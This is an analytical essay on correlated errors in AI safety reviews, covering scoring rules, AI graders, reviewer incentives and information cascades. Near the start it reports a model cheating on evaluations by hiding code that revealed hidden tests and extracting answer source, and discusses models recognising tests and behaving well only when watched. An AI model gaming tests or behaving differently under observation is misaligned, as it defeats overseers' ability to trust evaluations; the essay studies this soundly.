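A scoring rule can greatly change a result even when nobody has made a mistake. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

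In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

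The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Each rule has something in its favour. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for breaking the test, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the exploit hadn't been available. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether it would have, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but a reviewer worried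 about cyberattacks might think that skill at finding exploits is what matters.

Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A committee that saw only the 11.3-hour figure would conclude that the model trails the best, while one that saw only the 270-hour figure would conclude that it is a huge advance. Either committee could reason well from its figure and vote unanimously, but the choice of rule would already have decided the result.

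METR avoided this by publishing all three estimates and stating that none was robust. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the elicitation method influences the result before anyone chooses a scoring rule.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those are reasonable grounds, but this outside opinion rested partly on OpenAI's own measurements, so a reviewer who treated it as entirely separate evidence would count some of those measurements twice.

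### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model works out that it is being tested and acts accordingly. For example, the SWE-bench audit describes a problem whose tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had such a parameter, decided to add it, and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

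The model therefore recognised that hidden tests would judge its work and wrote a solution to suit them. OpenAI presents this single example as evidence of leaked answers, not as an experiment on test recognition. It doesn't show what the model would have done for an ordinary user with the same request. But a score that includes such solutions partly measures how well the model can guess what the testers want.

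GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is related, because many of its exploits targeted features that exist only in a test, such as the hidden test suite. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in the model. METR does not report how the model would have behaved if it had believed the tasks were real.

A more dangerous possibility is that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. METR finds the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that evaluators cannot settle this question with ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret, because it could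 come from a safe model or from an unsafe one that recognised the tests.

Adding tests does not solve this problem if the model recognises all of them. Suppose each of ten tests would independently reveal a dangerous tendency 60% of the time. All ten would miss it in about one case in 10,000. Now suppose that in 5% of cases the model recognises the whole set and behaves well throughout. All ten tests then miss the tendency about 5% of the time, and ten more tests of the same kind would not lower that figure. In the beta-factor model, recognition is a common cause of failure for all the tests.

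### AI models as graders

Labs also use AI models to check other models' work, because tests produce more output than people can read. In its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models for leaked answers and another model to label how much each had revealed. If an AI grader tends to make a certain mistake, that mistake can affect every score it assigns. If the model being graded makes the same mistake, the grader will mark the wrong answer as right.

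One possible remedy is to take a majority vote among several graders from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Three tests involved natural language inference, which in its usual form means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked the models to choose the better of two responses.

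On the main test of 1,000 questions, the average error correlation between two models was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The first five already supplied 1.96. The results on all four tests were similar:

| Test | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single model | Predicted if errors were independent |
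|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on the main test, by 0.2 percentage points, which Kohli treats as noise. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify the best model only by checking the answers. A lab that didn't know which model was best might pick an average one. The nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main test, so the panel was 4.5 points better than its average member.

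Unanimous answers were much less reliable than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. On the main test, the nine models all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. The models also tended to err in the same direction. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, and about half of their wrong answers to those questions were "contradiction".

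Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the seven models were worth 1.93 independent votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. A lab that uses a rival's model to check its own model's grading may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

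Rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the options made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each model's measured accuracy, following Nitzan and Paroush's rule for independent voters, raised accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points. The weights give better voters more influence but add no information that the voters lack.

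Kohli's method may somewhat overstate how correlated the models' errors are. On an ambiguous question, the answer most people chose may not be correct, so models that reject it together are not always wrong. But the correlation was also high on RewardBench, where the answers do not depend on a poll. And on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

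Kohli also estimates that groups of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three language tests, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated each group by drawing ten labels at random from the annotators' answers to each question. This method accounts for some questions being harder than others, but not for anything that might link the errors of particular people, such as a shared education or employer. The estimate is therefore not evidence that the reviewers at one lab would be more independent than a panel of AI models.

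The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli warns that newer ones might be less correlated. But other work is consistent with Kohli's results. Kohli reports that Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Two models that both missed a four-option question and chose among the wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

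### Reviewers who consult AI assistants

AI models can also link reviewers' errors in a less visible way. If all the reviewers ask the same AI assistant to explain the test report, its mistakes become a common cause of their errors. Kohli's results suggest that many of the mistakes would still coincide if the reviewers used assistants from different companies.

Asking several assistants may then give a reviewer false confidence. With an average correlation of 0.39, three assistants are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. Their own analysis of AI advisers is mathematical and involved no human participants.

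Assistants that share mistakes usually disagree less, so a reviewer can check whether there is less dissent than expected. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues propose checking whether real panels dissent less often than such a figure, but only after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

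Letting the assistants discuss the answer first may not help either. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts over several rounds, accuracy fell in every arrangement tested. Simple majority votes among three of the best five judges added only 0.06 percentage points, less than the margin of error, once accuracy was near 89%.

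### When voting among models helps

Voting among AI models sometimes improves accuracy. *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of AI models on bioengineering questions, compared many combinations of models on 359 multiple-choice questions. The best group of five answered 92.5% correctly, about nine more questions than the best single model, which scored 90.0%. The group included a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B, which suggests that a weak voter can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the strong ones.

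However, the researchers selected that group using the same 359 questions, so some of its success may be luck. They acknowledge that the 2.5-point gain is the most their search could show and that the group might do worse on new questions. They also suggest that similar errors among the strongest models may limit what voting can achieve.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) examined when combining models helps, using science questions and open-ended forensic tasks. Giving models equal weight worked well when they were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. When the most accurate pair in the forensic tasks differed widely in ability, combining them helped only if one had a weight between 1/12 and 1/6.

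Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction, because that study compared its panels with the average judge, while Kohli's panel failed to beat its own best judge. If a lab has tested its graders and one is clearly the best, adding weaker, correlated graders may lower accuracy. If the lab doesn't know which grader is best, a panel protects it against choosing a poor one.

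A lab can learn more about its AI graders than about its human reviewers. It can give the graders thousands of questions with known answers, measure how often they err together, and choose graders that make different mistakes. But errors in the answer key make these measurements less reliable, and the engineers who first checked SWE-bench Verified left at least 82 faulty problems in it.

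## A common employer: incentives that push every judgement the same way

Even if a lab fixes its tests and varies its reviewers' training, it still pays all of them. Honest reviewers can lean towards their employer's interests, because when evidence is ambiguous, people tend to be more convinced by the interpretation they prefer.

An incentive to approve can make every reviewer more lenient on every launch, which lowers their competence on unsafe models. The incentive can also be stronger for some launches than others, so that reviewers err together when the most is at stake.

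### A steady tilt towards approval

Suppose each reviewer judges 90% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones correctly, and that reviewers vote independently on any given model. One reviewer approves an unsafe model 55% of the time, and a majority of nine does so 62% of the time. Adding voters makes the group worse at catching unsafe models because each reviewer is wrong about them more than half the time.

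These reviewers may be as skilled as anyone else. Suppose each forms an impression of how dangerous a model is, with random errors that follow a bell curve, and approves the model if the impression falls below a certain bar. If the bar were midway between the typical safe model and the typical unsafe one, they would be right 72% of the time on both. Raising the bar by 0.7 standard deviations of their errors produces the 90% and 45% figures. The reviewers can still tell safe models from unsafe ones as well as before, but they approve more of both.

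| Number of reviewers | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models approved, no tilt | 28% | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| Unsafe models approved, with tilt | 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| Safe models rejected, with tilt | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

The tilt toward approval doubles a single reviewer's false approvals but multiplies those of a nine-member committee voting by majority by about eight. The tilted committee also almost never holds back a safe model, so a lab that judged it by how often it delayed harmless products would rate it highly.

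With this tilt, a vote to approve is only 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.90/0.55), while a vote to reject is 4.5 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.45/0.10). One rejection therefore slightly outweighs three approvals. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the review, a 6–3 vote for release means it is almost five times as likely to be unsafe as safe. After an 8–1 vote for release, the odds favour safety by about 11 to 1, compared with 377 to 1 for neutral reviewers with a competence of 0.7. This is one argument for requiring more than a bare majority to approve.

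### When the pressure varies

A constant bias does not make the reviewers' errors on unsafe models correlated, because each reviewer has the same 45% chance of being right on each one. A lab that measured only the error correlation on those models would miss the bias.

Reviewers' errors become correlated when the pressure to approve varies between launches. Suppose reviewers are right about unsafe models 80% of the time when little depends on the launch and 40% of the time when a lot does, and that launches are split evenly between the two kinds. Their average competence on unsafe models is 0.6, and the variance formula gives ρ = 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. A majority of nine reviewers approves 2% of unsafe models under low pressure and 73% under high pressure, or 38% overall. If the reviewers were right 60% of the time at every launch, the majority would approve 27%.

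Variation in pressure doesn't always increase the share of unsafe models approved. If competence on unsafe models is 0.7 under low pressure and 0.2 under high pressure, the average is 0.45, as in the first example, but the majority approves 54% of unsafe models instead of 62%. The committee works reasonably well on the half of launches with low pressure, whereas constant pressure would have impaired its judgement on those too. Under high pressure, however, it approves 98% of unsafe models. The launches with the most money at stake are likely to include a lab's most capable models, so the overall approval rate may understate the danger.

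### Forensic experts who work for one side

The best evidence that an employer's interests can shift an expert's judgement comes from research on forensic experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from their case files, and randomly assigned them to believe that they were working for the prosecution or the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how the researchers kept the experiment realistic. The experts attended a two-day workshop on the risk-assessment tests in exchange for agreeing to consult for a state agency. Weeks later they returned, met a real attorney and scored four files, unaware that everyone had the same ones.

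Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The two groups' average scores differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations (*d* = 0.85). At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

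The 0.85 is the largest effect, and not every expert was biased. The experiment also compared two partisan groups with each other, so it didn't measure how far either moved from a neutral score. If each moved half the distance, the tilt would be about 0.42 standard deviations. In the launch committee above, a tilt of that size would lead one reviewer to approve 44% of unsafe models, and a majority of nine would approve 35%, up from 8%. The 0.85 comes from a very different task, but it suggests that a tilt large enough to matter is realistic.

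In court, experts for opposing sides have biases that partly offset each other. A launch committee made up of employees is more like a trial in which one side hired every expert, so its members' biases tend to point the same way.

Experts may also lean one way before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty about which capital cases they would accept. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. The survey recorded what the psychologists said they would do, not how they judged cases. But AI labs probably have a similar filter, since someone who thinks nobody should build such models is unlikely to apply.

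### Auditors and the limits of paying for accuracy

Auditors are closer to safety reviewers because they decide whether to approve someone else's work. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21% of the time (*p* = 0.037), a difference of roughly 0.37 standard deviations.

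The effect appeared even though the client was imaginary and the auditors earned nothing by pleasing it. They also had reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the rules gave no clear answer, so nobody can say which group was closer to the truth. The difference in how the two groups valued the disputed items was also not statistically significant.

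When approval rates are this low, voting also reduces the damage from the tilt. If every case had the average approval rate, a majority of nine company auditors would approve 9% of the doubtful accounts, and a majority of nine investor auditors would approve 2%. The tilt would still matter, but both panels would reject most doubtful accounts. Voting makes a tilt worse only if the tilt raises the typical reviewer's chance of approving above one half.

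In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company, which a panel of professors valued at $14 million. Each agent advised a client and then gave the researchers a private valuation, earning an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents' own estimates of how much their role had influenced them accounted for only about $1 million of this gap of nearly $8 million.

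The agents' private estimates stayed biased even though the agents stood to gain from accuracy, so a lab probably couldn't remove a bias by telling its reviewers to be objective. Forensic evaluators likewise see more bias in their colleagues' judgements than in their own, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*.

The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents were biased whether they earned a fixed fee or their pay depended on the sale price or the client's goodwill. In a third experiment, where every agent earned a fixed $9, sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a partisan matters more than money. If they are right, taking away reviewers' shares would not remove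 the bias, because the reviewers would still work for the company.

I think the null result on money is weak evidence about someone with millions of dollars in shares, though. Only 56 people played agents in each experiment, and the sums were a few dollars.

### Votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and some members have financial ties to the companies involved. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011 in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties (*p* = 0.03). Those who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member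 with no ties would support a drug half the time, these odds ratios imply that a member with ties only to the sponsor would support it 60% of the time, and one who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor 83% of the time.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, *p* = 0.48). An employee of an AI lab is more like the members with ties only to the sponsor, and a salary is a stronger tie than an occasional consulting fee.

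The number of members with financial ties matters too. About 13% of members had a conflict in the median FDA meeting, according to Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), whereas everyone on a lab's internal committee has one. Suppose members without ties have a 40% chance of approving a drug that deserves rejection, and that the odds ratio of 1.49 raises this to 50% for members with ties. A majority of nine members without ties would approve the drug 27% of the time. Replacing one of them with a member who has ties raises this to 29%, and replacing all nine raises it to 50%.

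This evidence is weaker than the forensic experiment because nobody assigned the ties at random. A company may recruit advisers who already like its products, and committee members may also influence one another during a meeting. Two earlier studies found no significant relationship. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relationship using the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts and a significant negative one using a broader measure.

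People with financial ties may also know more. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, estimated skill and bias separately and found that advisers with industry ties were more likely to vote for a drug but also more skilled. Removing the ties would have had only a small effect on the votes. Cooper and Golec report that when an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. A lab that replaced its own staff with people who had no stake might therefore get less bias, less knowledge and more approvals.

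### What reviewers at AI labs stand to gain or lose

The sums at AI labs are far larger than in any of these studies. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though this probably hides large differences. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns 1.3% of the company and was worth an estimated $19.8 billion at the offer price. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, he was one of the two people who decided whether a model had reached a threshold.

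Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit to a number of shares, a price and a date at least 30 days in advance, and many must wait 60. These rules make it harder for a reviewer who knows about a coming delay to sell before the news, but they also expose the reviewer to any fall in the share price that the delay causes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, several of the later dates when insiders can sell come shortly after the company reports its results, so postponing a major product just before those dates could cost staff money.

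OpenAI had not yet gone public when Anthropic listed. ETV Bharat reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and that it might list in 2027. A company preparing to list has reason to show growth, and a model held back for safety brings in no revenue.

Careers create incentives, as shares do. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so members who want another term depend on the people whose launches they review. There is no public evidence that leadership has dropped anyone for a cautious recommendation, but outsiders would struggle to check because the framework does not name the members. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, was chairing the group.

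Departures can change a committee's decisions even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three of nine reviewers recognise unsafe models 80% of the time and the other six 45% of the time. Deciding by majority vote, the committee approves 33% of unsafe models. If the three leave and their replacements are only as accurate as the other six, it approves 62%.

OpenAI has lost many senior safety staff. According to Obsolete, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October. The head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to healthcare work in 2025. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar had left by August 2026. They left for different reasons, and their replacements may be just as cautious,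 but Leike connected his departure to the company's priorities, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate. This gives reviewers who object some protection. But reading ambiguous evidence too generously is not a violation, so the policy is little help to a reviewer who thinks the majority is wrong and worries about saying so.

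### Incentives to be careful

An employee with $44 million in shares also stands to lose money if a bad release harms the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that failing to manage safety risks could harm its business.

Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to avoid disasters, but only to the extent that disasters hurt the company. Suppose a delay would cut the share price by 2% and a serious accident after release would halve it. The delay would cost the average employee about $0.9 million and the accident about $22 million, so on financial grounds alone the employee should prefer release whenever the chance of an accident is below 4%. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and few members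 of the public would accept a 4% chance of that.

A reviewer also cannot control some of the risk. Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a rival's accident would also lower the value of Anthropic's shares, careful review at Anthropic protects only part of that value.

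Many people join these companies because they worry about the technology, and their fear of catastrophe may outweigh money. I think this is the best reason to doubt that lab reviewers are as biased as the forensic experts, who had no comparable personal stake in the outcome. But concern for safety can also favour release. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic as telling investors that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. A reviewer who believes this may see delay as dangerous too, because it would let less careful companies get ahead.

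According to the same article, Amodei and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI called in September 2026 for a slowdown to focus on safety. This doesn't show that any of them would hold back alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the industry does. Executives who feel strong pressure to release have good reason to want a rule that binds their competitors too.

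Actual delays are better evidence. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Next Web points out that something inside the company still stopped a model's release, whatever had happened to the Preparedness team. These decisions show that commercial pressure does not always win.

Delays do not rule out a tilt, because the tilted committee in the first example still rejects 38% of unsafe models. Suppose one model in five is unsafe. Over ten launches, the tilted committee would have a 55% chance of holding back at least one model, and the neutral committee a 94% chance. Seeing at least one delay therefore raises the odds that the committee is neutral rather than tilted by a factor of only about 1.7. A long record of delays would be much stronger evidence of neutrality, particularly if it included the lab's most profitable models.

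### Testing a lab's own reviewers

None of this shows that the reviewers at any particular lab are biased, or by how much. A lab could find out by adapting the forensic experiment. It could collect evidence on models whose dangerous abilities later became clear, remove the names, and ask its reviewers to judge them. It would tell a random half of the reviewers that the models were their own company's and the other half that they were a competitor's. If the first group approved more of the models, the difference would measure the effect of the employer's interest.

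Comparing employees with outsiders would be easier to do but harder to interpret, since employees might approve more models simply because they know them better. A problem with the random version is that reviewers may recognise their company's model from the results.

A large bias towards the reviewers' own employer would be fairly easy to detect. If reviewers recognised 72% of dangerous models when they thought a competitor had built them and 45% when they thought their own company had, about 50 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An effect as small as the auditors' would need about 450 in each group. Nine reviewers judging the same few files would not provide that many independent judgements, so the lab would need more files, more reviewers, or other labs willing to run the same test.

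## Social ties and discussion before the vote

Shared training, tests and employers can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes even if they never speak to one another. Reviewers at the same company usually do speak, and their conversations can make a committee more or less accurate. It helps when a reviewer shares evidence that the others lack, but when a reviewer shares only a conclusion, colleagues who adopt it add votes without adding information.

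Discussion before a vote can correlate the votes even when the ballot is secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret votes cannot influence one another, but that voters who have discussed the question have already influenced one another. A remark that nine reviewers hear in a meeting is a common cause of their nine votes, just as a test report they all read is.

### Passing on evidence

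In the earlier example, nine reviewers share evidence that is misleading in a fifth of cases, and their majority is right 80% of the time. Suppose that in half of the misleading cases, one reviewer finds the fault, perhaps by reading the attempts that a scoring script rejected, and explains it to the others. If this raises everyone's specific competence in those cases from 0.3 to 0.8, the majority is right 89% of the time.

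Discussion of this kind can improve a verdict while making the votes completely dependent. Suppose nine reviewers each hold a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They share all nine pieces, and everyone votes for the side that more of the evidence supports. Their votes are always identical, so the error correlation is 1 and the effective number of votes is 1. But the verdict is right 90% of the time, as often as a majority of nine independent reviewers. The correlation would also be 1 if eight reviewers copied the ninth, so a chair who knew only the correlation could not tell the two committees apart.

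*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of US drug and device committees, reviews earlier research showing that people in groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. They often keep private knowledge to themselves because explaining it takes effort and they worry about how experts will judge them.

Repetition can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. If three colleagues mention the same test result, which is right 70% of the time, a listener who takes it for three separate results will be 93% sure instead of 70%. Braha and de Aguiar report that Dietrich and Spiekermann showed in 2025 that overcounting widely shared evidence can make a majority less competent after it deliberates.

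### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, people judge in turn, and the earlier judgements become so persuasive that later people rationally ignore their own evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the process in 1992.

Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and nine reviewers each have private evidence that is right 70% of the time. They state their conclusions in turn without giving reasons.

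1. Ana's evidence suggests that the model is safe, and she says so. Her colleagues can infer what her evidence was, so the odds that the model is safe become 7 to 3.
2. Ben's evidence also suggests that it is safe. He agrees, and the odds rise to 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. If his evidence had pointed the other way, it would have cancelled Ana's and left the odds even. Assume that he would then have gone by his own evidence.
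3. Cara's evidence suggests that the model is unsafe, which cuts the odds to 7 to 3. Safe is still the better bet, so she says "safe" and honestly believes it.
4. Dev knows that Cara would have said "safe" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He faces the same odds of 5.4 to 1 that she did, and he also says "safe", as do the other five.

The committee's 9–0 vote reflects the evidence of only two people. A chair who treated the nine votes as independent would put the odds that the committee is right at about 2,050 to 1, but the actual odds are 5.4 to 1. The committee is also unanimous in 58% of cases, compared with 4% for nine independent reviewers.

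If Ana and Ben disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two reviewers start as if no one had voted. Across all possible orders of evidence, a majority of nine who speak in turn is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% if they vote independently, and adding reviewers cannot raise this above 84.5%. But the average reviewer is right 79% of the time instead of 70%, because later speakers learn from earlier ones.

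Cara could have prevented the cascade by describing her evidence instead of stating her conclusion, since her colleagues would then have had three pieces of evidence to weigh. A reviewer with much better evidence could also end the cascade, but after two matching statements, they should dissent only if their own evidence is right more than about 84% of the time.

A respected first speaker can start a cascade alone. If reviewers believe that their manager is right 90% of the time, they will treat the manager's opinion as 9-to-1 evidence, which outweighs any one reviewer's own evidence, and everyone will agree with the manager. If the manager is actually right only 70% of the time, the committee will also be right only 70% of the time.

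Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one draw, which pointed to the correct urn two times in three, and then they announced their guesses in turn. When it was rational to follow the early guesses, most groups did, sometimes to the wrong answer. The participants knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, but reviewers at a lab must guess how reliable a colleague's opinion is, so they may follow it too readily or not readily enough.

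### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments on social influence have produced results that seem to conflict, partly because some measure a group's average estimate and others its majority vote. To compare the two measures, suppose a model can complete 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and the capability threshold is 78. Five reviewers separately estimate how many tasks the model can complete, and each votes that it has crossed the threshold if their estimate is at least 78.

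| What happens after the first estimates | Estimates | Average | Votes for "crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 85, 82, 80, 73, 40 | 72 | 3 of 5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 78.5, 77, 76, 72.5, 56 | 72 | 1 of 5 |
| Only the least accurate moves halfway to the average | 85, 82, 80, 73, 56 | 75.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the reviewer who said 80 | 82.5, 81, 80, 76.5, 60 | 76 | 3 of 5 |
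| Everyone moves halfway to the reviewer who said 40 | 62.5, 61, 60, 56.5, 40 | 56 | 0 of 5 |

In 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing reported a pattern like the one in the second row of the table. According to the abstract in Knowledge Problem's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 144 people answered factual questions over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average or all of the other answers, while a control group saw nothing. Estimates converged among those who saw other answers, but the groups did not become more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates, and people became more confident without good reason. In the second row, the correct answer, 80, falls outside the range. The average stays the same, but a correct 3–2 vote becomes an incorrect 4–1 vote.

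In a larger online experiment in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that when everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate as people revised their answers, even though the answers converged. People who had started further from the truth tended to revise more, as in the third row. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate, as in the last two rows.

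Voting order and a central figure don't explain why these two experiments had different results, because people in both answered alone first, and Lorenz and colleagues gave nobody special influence. Part of the explanation may be that 144 people were too few to show a modest improvement in the average. The rest depends on who revises their answers, since the average improves if the less accurate people revise most but not if everyone revises equally. Nobody knows which is more common on a safety committee, where the most senior member may be the least willing to change their mind, however accurate they are.

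Voting order matters more in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021). Frey and van de Rijt note that earlier experiments found that groups improved when people voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing the others'. They argue that groups do worse if people see others' votes before voting independently. In their experiments, people chose between two answers one after another. As in the cascade example, individual votes became more accurate on average, but majorities were wrong more often.

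In their appendix, Frey and van de Rijt compare independent groups with groups that saw earlier votes, session by session, on 25 questions. In the first four sessions, the majority was correct on 24, 24, 21 and 22 questions in the independent groups, and on 21, 17, 19 and 21 in the groups that saw earlier votes. Counting the later sessions too, the independent groups did better in all but one, which was a tie.

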